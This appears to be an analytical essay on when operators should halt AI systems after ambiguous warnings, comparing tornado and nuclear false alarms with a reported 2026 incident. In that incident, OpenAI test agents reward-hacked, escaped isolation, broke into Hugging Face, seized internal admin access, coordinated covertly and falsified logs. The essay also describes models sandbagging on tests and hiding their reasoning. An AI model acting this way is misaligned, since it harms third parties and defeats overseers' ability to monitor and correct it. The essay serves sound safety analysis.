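Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether people stop listening after false alarms, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. It used a regression to separate the effect of false alarms from that of other factors, such as the strength of the tornado and how early the warning came.

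Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held for ratios calculated over different areas and periods. The study also concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

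This is serious but indirect evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because the study counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in some way that the regression did not control for.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey that asked 804 residents what they had done during 17 severe-weather events, within a month of each event. Each additional percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 2% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 5% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Yet people in counties with more false alarms were not clearly more aware of them. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true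 ratio was above 50% in most places.

It is hard to explain how false alarms could change people's behaviour without changing how common they think false alarms are. The survey's average response rate was only 11%, and its 17 events gave few different false-alarm ratios to compare. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to county records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would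 second-guess it.

These answers rely on people's memories and their predictions about themselves. The average false alarm ratio across counties was also about 87%, so the study mostly compared places with many false alarms to places with even more. We can learn little from it about what happens when a reliable warning system starts making mistakes, and an AI developer that has rarely stopped a system may be closer to that situation.

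Earlier research is just as divided. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. They also cite Ripberger and colleagues, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond. An operator therefore cannot protect its credibility just by stopping less often.

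The effect is plausible enough to include in F, but it would change few decisions unless it were very large. Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical training run, each false alarm also made staff 20 percentage points less likely to act on a true alarm during the next 100 runs. That would add about $0.9 billion to F and raise the threshold for stopping from 0.1% to about 0.28%. The 0.9% chance of danger after an alarm would still justify stopping.

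An operator may be able to limit the damage by explaining what happened. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that warning agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust by being open. By that standard, the government handled the Fable 5 order badly, because it gave customers no specific reason for the shutdown.

### Preparing a fallback

A fallback is a substitute that takes over when the main system stops. It might be an older AI model, conventional software or people doing the work by hand. For example, a developer that suspected that its newest model was helping attackers could send its customers' security work to an older model, with human experts on call to check the results. The developer would need to adapt and test the older model for that work beforehand.

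Suppose that needlessly withdrawing a widely used model costs $0.5 billion, of which $0.3 billion is harm to users, and that missing a real danger costs $500 billion. If a fallback prevents all of the harm to users, the cost of a needless withdrawal drops to $0.2 billion, and the probability of danger needed to justify a stop drops from 0.1% to 0.04%. If the probability of danger after an alarm were 0.06%, a stop would be justified with the fallback but not without it.

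In June, Anthropic's customers could partly fall back on the company's other models, which stayed online. A plan for returning to normal can also limit the losses by shortening the stop. Perez found no law that specifies who may authorise an AI system's return to service or on what evidence, so Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions while the models were offline. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

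Developers have limited reason to pay for fallbacks, because much of the benefit goes to their customers and the public. California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A stronger proposal is for regulators to make developers of widely used systems prepare and pay for fallbacks, much as hospitals must have backup power.

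The main objection is that keeping a fallback ready is expensive even if nobody ever needs it. The developer must reserve chips for the older model and keep testing it, while customers must keep enough trained staff to work without AI. In the example, if a needless withdrawal happened once in ten years, the fallback would save users an average of $30 million a year, which would not cover a readiness cost of $50 million.

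But this leaves out a benefit of the fallback, which is that it lets the operator act on weaker evidence. At a 0.06% probability of danger, the expected loss is $300 million if the model keeps running and about $200 million if the operator stops it and uses the fallback. One such alarm a year would save another $100 million on average, more than enough to pay for the fallback.

The calculation depends on the fallback being safe. An older model from the same developer may have the same flaw, especially if a shared training method caused it. Attackers may be able to bypass the older model's safeguards too. A fallback that does not use AI avoids these problems but will often be slower and more expensive. Requiring one makes most sense where an interruption could endanger people, as in a hospital, rather than merely inconvenience them.

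## Why evidence of danger is hard to read

To use the stopping threshold, an operator must estimate how likely the danger is. Most signs of danger also have an innocent explanation, so the operator has to consider how often the same sign would appear if nothing were wrong.

### What else the evidence could mean

A monitor's alert shows that a model did something unusual, but often not why. In May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave a model in training the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI says the model kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to force its way onto the internet. A reviewer alerted to this attempt might well have blamed the task, fixed it and moved on. The attempt was also evidence of how the model behaved when it met an obstacle, but that is easier to see in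 hindsight.

A failed evaluation may reflect the test conditions more than the model. Testers often remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. A failure without these protections would greatly overstate the danger to ChatGPT's users, but it would still be a fair measure of the danger inside the laboratory, where OpenAI was running agents without them.

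Passing an evaluation can be just as misleading, because some models behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, found that models distinguishing tests from real use had become more common. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety* carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks them or that it held back. Awareness of testing could also cause a false alarm if a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does something it would not do in real use.

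Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The written steps may leave out what actually caused the behaviour, even when they seem to explain it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. Reasoning that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

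Even accurate reasoning can mislead someone who reads only part of it. OpenAI quotes an agent that was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A reviewer who read the reasoning during the pause would have been reassured.

An incident outside the laboratory shows that harm has occurred, but may not show which system was responsible or how much difference AI made. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, pointed to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Skilled attackers might have done much of the same work with other tools. A developer deciding whether to withdraw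 a model after such an attack would need to know what the model had added.

### The Hugging Face incident as it unfolded

OpenAI faced most of these ambiguities before and during the break-in at Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Its agents, and others before them, left notes for one another on an internal service meant for downloading software.

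The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report. The less alarming explanations are possible readings of the evidence, and OpenAI has not attributed them to its staff.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI could see | A less alarming explanation | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Faulty settings in a few training tasks | The activity continued, and news of the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
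| June 27 | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | A hacking test naturally produces hacking | On-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required" |
| July 4–5 | An outage, then signs that someone had taken administrator control of the download service | A security hole that engineers could close | They took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
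| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure of an intrusion | An unrelated outside attacker | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | A separate internal problem | They investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Credentials and other traces that matched Hugging Face's investigation | None that was plausible | They told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running at all |
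| July 23–25 | The results of the wider investigation | None that was plausible | They locked up the weights by July 23 and halted all training and use of the model, and of models derived from it, on July 25 |

The agents had regained internet access on July 8, the day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI discovered the connection almost by chance. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Meanwhile, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The halt on July 25 missed another copy of a model from the same family, which staff found and shut down on July 29.

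### What looked alarming at the time

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's two accounts, published on August 26, differ slightly on this point. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says that they "should have". In the blog post, OpenAI admits a mistake, not just that an earlier stop was possible.

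Warnings look clearer to people who know the outcome than they did at the time. Yudkowsky (2017) describes this hindsight bias in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. People looking back know which signs mattered and consider only one meaning for each, while people at the time have to pick those signs out from many others that turn out not to matter.

The network scan on June 27 is the easiest warning to excuse. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so even a well-behaved agent might set off a security alert. To judge the on-call staff fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the staff had also found the message board, which was not part of the test, and they would have lost little by ending one evaluation run.

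The forbidden internet access in late May should have looked alarming at the time. A faulty setting might have explained it, but that would still have meant the agents' isolation had failed. The discovery on July 5 was more serious, and OpenAI took the service offline the same day. Its decision to repair the hole the agents had used and restart the tests two days later is harder to defend, because agents willing to take over one internal service might well try another.

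OpenAI's most important failure may have been that nobody put the warnings together. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one run in 10,000 is dangerous and that a run should be stopped if its probability of being dangerous is above 0.1%. A sign that is five times as likely in a dangerous run raises that probability only to about 0.05%, so three people who each saw one such sign would all let the run continue. If the signs were independent, someone who saw all three would put the probability at about 1.2% and stop the run. Signs with a common cause count for less, which is one reason missile-warning systems compare independent sensors. But the forbidden internet access, the message board and the takeover of an internal service were different enough that together they made a much stronger case than any one did alone.

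OpenAI was also missing some of the best evidence, because it was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that the agents' reasoning was informative, despite the general problems with such evidence. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, though, because OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood, and had used the investigation to improve them at catching this type of behaviour.

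### Gaming a score or pursuing a hostile aim

The agents behaved like attackers, but their apparent goal was a good test result. OpenAI attributes what happened mainly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

There is good evidence for this reading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents apparently turned to cheating where honest work had failed. Training probably encouraged the habit, since OpenAI found earlier cases in which a model had tampered with its surroundings to complete a task and been rewarded for it.

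Even so, it took weeks to establish what the agents wanted. The first people to write about the attack assumed that the agents had targeted Hugging Face to steal the answers. Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, they found that the agents could already work out the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face had inferred that the automatic scorer would check how they got their answers, and they wanted information about it so that they could fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

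Whether an agent is gaming a score or pursuing a hostile aim affects what it is likely to do next. If it is gaming a score, its developer may be able to solve much of the problem by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents that stop and report them. An agent with a hostile aim might behave well on the repaired tasks and wait for a better opportunity.

But gaming a score can produce much of the behaviour that people fear from a hostile system. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access that might help the group. Others tried to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents refused to take part, though, and OpenAI found little sign that the falsified records were meant to deceive human reviewers rather than automatic graders.

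Much of this evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to help them read it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. An operator that insisted on knowing the motive before shutting a model down might wait a long time. When a model is already breaking into other companies' computers, the harm is the same whatever its motive, so uncertainty about the motive is a poor reason to keep it running.

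### Claude Opus 4: a precaution without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell from its tests whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had been able to rule this out for its earlier models. The company released the new model with stricter safeguards, including classifiers to block dangerous requests about such weapons and tighter security against theft of the weights. It said it had not established that the model needed these safeguards.

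Other developers made similar decisions that year. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Digi24's *Deepfake-uri mai realiste, dependență de chatboți și riscuri biologice* names Anthropic among them. This doubt is hard to remove because nobody can ethically test a model by having volunteers build a weapon. Testers must use substitutes, such as asking people to write a plan with the model's help, but a good plan may not be much use in a laboratory.

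Anthropic acted on weaker evidence than OpenAI had on July 5, 2026, since nobody had seen Claude Opus 4 do anything comparable. Its precaution also had relatively minor drawbacks. Customers could still use the model, though the classifiers would sometimes block a harmless question, and Anthropic had to pay for the extra security. A small probability of danger was therefore enough to justify the precaution. The decision would have been much harder if Anthropic could have reduced the danger only by canceling the release.

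Anthropic treated unresolved doubt as a reason for caution, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff treated it as a reason to carry on in June 2026. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach, and now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. Nobody can tell from the absence of harm whether Anthropic's precaution was necessary, and the same is true of the withdrawal of Fable 5.

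### Smoke under the door

People can also fail to act on ambiguous evidence because nobody around them seems worried. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, and pumped white smoke in through a vent. A social psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, gives the results. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes. By then, someone had reported it in only 12% of the groups of three, and in five of the eight groups nobody ever did, even when smoke filled the room. When the researchers placed a student with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% of the students reported it.

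If people had behaved in groups as they did alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure, looks at the others and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, without realising that the others are doing the same.

The experiment was small, and later research suggests that the effect depends on how clear the danger is. The textbook cites a 2011 analysis by Fischer and colleagues of more than 105 studies, which confirmed that people help less when others are present but found a smaller difference when the need was unambiguous. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites evidence that the effect disappears or reverses in dangerous emergencies. In security-camera footage of public violence from three countries, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten incidents.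 The original finding is therefore most relevant when people cannot tell whether there is an emergency, as staff usually cannot when they see an early warning about an AI system.

Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, drew a more pessimistic lesson. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for reacting. He predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive without any such alarm. The signs of its approach would always be open to dispute, and people who waited for one that everyone accepted would wait until it was too late.

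Yudkowsky's argument about whether people would prepare for a future technology also applies to stopping a particular system. An employee who asks to halt a costly training run may worry more about looking foolish than about being wrong. If so, more evidence will not help much unless colleagues also see it and agree on what it means.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that even real fire alarms do not work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing fire alarm, people surrounded by unconcerned actors still stayed in their seats. Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but denies that it stops them from acting until an unmistakable sign appears. More often, evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Grace thinks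 an alarm may still be useful because a cautious person can show sceptics evidence that does not depend on one person's judgement.

The Hugging Face incident fits parts of both accounts. From late May to early July, staff in different parts of OpenAI saw warning signs and did not stop the activity, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But no public evidence shows that embarrassment was the reason, and the simpler explanation is that they disagreed about what they were seeing or did not know what others had seen. After July 20 the company acted decisively, though too late for Hugging Face, and by then more than a thousand employees of AI companies were calling for ways to slow the field. This is closer to Grace's account, in which evidence mounts and people become more willing to speak.

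### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma is usually less severe for an operator. An operator can easily reverse a pause in training and can investigate its own system during the pause. A law based on a mistaken view of the danger may last for years, and governments often depend on companies for the information they need. An operator therefore has good reason to act on weaker evidence than a legislature would want.

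Some people hope that a serious but limited incident will resolve the dilemma by showing everyone that the danger is real. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and paused some of its training afterward. In February 2026, months before the break-in, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that growing evidence made international cooperation more likely.

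People who agree on what the agents did still disagree about what it means. OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew them away from their goals. Platformer quotes Cotra's view that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Some investors dismiss the resulting talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to shape regulation in their favour.

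More evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. They therefore did not study the following week, when agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also quoted by Platformer, argued that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI during that time. He doubted that they had, mainly because the consequences would have become obvious by then.

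## What nuclear false alarms show and do not show

Between 1979 and 1983, computers in the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear attack. In the best-known case, a Soviet officer disbelieved the warning, and many people credit him with preventing a war. Acting on a missile warning is very different from shutting down an AI system, so his example does not show that an AI operator should let a system run when an alarm sounds.

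### The night of September 26, 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was on duty that night at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow. He was covering for a sick colleague, according to Chatham House. The centre ran Oko, a new group of satellites that watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of a launch. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. On September 1, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

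Shortly after midnight a siren sounded, and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second launch, then three more, and the warning changed to "missile strike".

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch, although Chatham House says poor weather made a visual check impossible. Readings from other Oko satellites matched the alarm. Radar operators, who used a separate system, told Petrov they had seen nothing. He had about ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

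Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. His briefings had always described an American attack as massive, and five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to strike back. Oko had entered service only nine months earlier, before it was fully ready. The alert had also passed all 28 or 29 required checks, more easily than he thought a real detection could.

The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites could give perhaps 30. Even in a real attack, the radars would probably have detected nothing in the first ten minutes.

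Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The computers had probably already sent the alarm up the chain of command, and his superiors wanted his assessment, so accounts that say he kept the alarm to himself are probably wrong. He was not certain when he made the report, and later put the odds at 50-50. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the American missile field and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds could then have reflected a glare as bright as a missile's exhaust. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

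Petrov's commander praised him at first. Investigators then questioned him and reprimanded him for failing to keep the logbook, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for the faulty equipment. He received no official reward, because honouring him would have meant blaming the system's influential designers. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s. He later received several international awards, but always maintained that he had only done his job.

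### Would a different answer have started a war?

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the Soviet Union had no policy of firing its missiles as soon as it believed a warning (launch on warning), although the popular version of the story assumes it did. Soviet planners considered the policy in the late 1960s and rejected it because they could not detect an attack early enough to decide safely, and because they expected enough missiles to survive in hardened silos to retaliate afterwards.

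Petrov was also a long way from the final decision. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above him. If all of them had believed the alarm, the country's leaders could have issued a "preliminary command", which would have made it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then have waited for sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and there would have been none because no missiles were coming. Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely".

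Earlier mistakes support this view. In January 1978, during an official's visit, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a training program that simulated a Chinese missile attack. He had not told headquarters, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, without starting the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake.

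Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, took nearly the opposite view. The National Security Archive (2019) describes him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. He thought the Soviet Union in 1983 was "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it", and called Petrov's alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

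Some evidence supports Blair's picture of Soviet fear. In a 1984 letter published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB wrote that the agency's most important work was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". In a 1989 assessment, American intelligence could not rule out a Soviet first strike in a crisis. A frightened leadership might therefore have treated a confirmed alarm as a reason to attack, whatever the procedure for retaliation required.

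If Podvig is right, Petrov's report made a correct decision easier, but a mistake by him would almost certainly not have caused a war. Only a few minutes and a few frightened people may have stood between the false alarm and a launch if Blair is right. Podvig has the better evidence about the procedure. A Russian Nuclear Forces Project post (2019) cites Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig had interviewed about Soviet strategy, as saying that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning.

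But Podvig accepts that the equipment would have allowed a launch on warning, so the procedure prevented one only if the leaders chose to wait. The higher command centres might also have been less of a safeguard than they appear. Petrov told the BBC that if he had confirmed the attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". Several levels of review give little protection if the reviewers at each level trust the level below. The risk of war was probably low, but nobody can estimate it reliably.

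Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he points out that Petrov could not have known what would happen if he confirmed the alarm, and that it took courage to contradict a computer that its designers were so proud of.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States was more willing than the Soviet Union to act on a warning, so a false warning could have been more dangerous there. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, combined data from satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon, a reserve command centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

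On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command all showed a large Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation, that a technician had loaded a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this slightly, reporting that software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Ten fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's flying command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Radar operators then confirmed that they saw no missiles.

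Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was also worried, because such alarms were not rare and officials seemed complacent about them.

In one false alarm, a call woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with a report of 250 missiles. He asked for confirmation before disturbing the president. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was within a minute of telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, which fits the hour better.

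The fault behind the June alarm first appeared on May 28, when one screen showed 2,020 missiles and another showed 9,000. The false readings vanished within seconds and nobody took action. On June 3 the false reports lasted about half an hour. The timeline below mostly follows Podvig's reconstruction in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Some times are approximate because the official records differ.

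| Washington time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Two submarine-launched missiles at Strategic Air Command, then 200 after 18 seconds | Strategic Air Command called NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 2:27 | The warning continued | Bomber and tanker crews went to their aircraft and started the engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | The screen at Strategic Air Command cleared | NORAD gave the all-clear, and crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard |
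| 2:31 | 2,020 land-based missiles at Strategic Air Command | The crews remained in their aircraft |
| 2:37 | 200 submarine-launched missiles at the Pentagon | Officers tried to find the source of the data |
| 2:39–2:40 | Soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed | The Pentagon called a conference, and NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49–2:51 | Conflicting reports | The Pentagon called a higher-level conference, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off |
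| 2:54 | No attack on any sensor | NORAD formally confirmed that there was no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | No attack on any sensor | The conference and the bomber alert ended |

The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false attack.

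*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, gives three reasons why officers disbelieved the screens. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at different centres showed different attacks. The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war.

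Podvig is less impressed. Within minutes, NORAD had said there was no attack, yet the Pentagon later called two conferences, and the second led to an aircraft taking off. Officers had procedures for responding to a warning but apparently no simple way to say they did not trust the equipment. On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The false missile warnings returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended.

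### How the response grew with the evidence

American officers dealt with doubtful signals almost every day. Their first step was a missile display conference, a call between duty officers at the four command centres. If a threat seemed possible, they could call a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people and started measures to protect aircraft and commanders. The final step, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater give the following totals.

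| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless launches, changes to the sensors and natural events that resembled launches. Computer failures in November 1979 and June 1980 prompted two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two followed a falling rocket body that registered on radar as a missile in October 1979, and a Soviet training launch in March 1980.

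This is a graded response, in which people take minor, reversible steps on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for drastic ones. Starting a bomber's engines used some fuel and woke the crew, but could save the aircraft from a missile only minutes away. Sending the bomber to attack would have required many further decisions by senior leaders. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that Strategic Air Command started engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

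Even a reversible step can be dangerous if someone else reacts to it. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis.

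After June 1980, Strategic Air Command made it harder to trigger even the first step, alerting the crews. Its duty officer had previously alerted them at any sign of attack. The new rule, recorded in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, required either direct data from the sensors or a statement from NORAD of at least medium confidence. This change was sensible because the officer could check the sensor data almost immediately. If confirmation had taken ten minutes, the old rule might have been better.

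### Comparing a missile alarm with an AI alarm

Someone might use Petrov's example to argue that an AI operator should usually keep a system running when the evidence of danger is doubtful. The argument needs four premises:

1. Most alarms are false.
2. The person on duty has good independent reasons to judge whether an alarm is true.
3. Waiting will reveal the truth while there is still time to respond.
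4. Acting on a false alarm would do irreversible harm.

None of the 147 possible threats that American officers discussed in those 18 months was an attack. AI monitors also raise many false alarms, so the premise that most alarms are false is plausible for AI. But as the threshold formula shows, this alone is a poor reason to ignore an alarm.

AI operators are less able than Petrov was to judge an alarm by its appearance. Petrov had a clear idea of what an American attack should look like, and five missiles did not fit it. Nobody has a comparable description of how a dangerous AI system will behave. The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents leaving notes on a service meant for downloading software. An operator who dismissed small or strange signs for not resembling a disaster would have missed it.

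Waiting was also safer for Petrov than it often is for an AI operator. If the missiles had been real, the first explosions would have confirmed the attack within half an hour. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union could still have retaliated, because it had designed its forces to survive a first strike. By the estimate in one Soviet document, only 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 American targets. An AI operator who waits may learn nothing, for example if the model behaves well only during tests. If the model is stealing passwords or copying itself to other computers, waiting may also make it harder to stop.

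The biggest difference is what happens when someone believes a false alarm. A Soviet launch would have killed millions of people, and nobody could have called the missiles back. The threat of retaliation may deter an attack, but launching would not have protected the Soviet Union from a real one, since the American missiles would already have been in flight. Stopping an AI system, by contrast, can prevent the harm, and the operator can usually restart the system if the alarm proves false.

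Caution about irreversible steps supports Petrov's decision to disbelieve the alarm in 1983, because doing so kept more options open. The same caution supports pausing most AI systems when there are serious but unproven signs of danger, because a temporary stop keeps more options open than letting them run. The bomber crews of June 1980 are a closer parallel to an AI pause than Petrov is, because they took a protective step on weak evidence and reversed it when the evidence turned out to be wrong.

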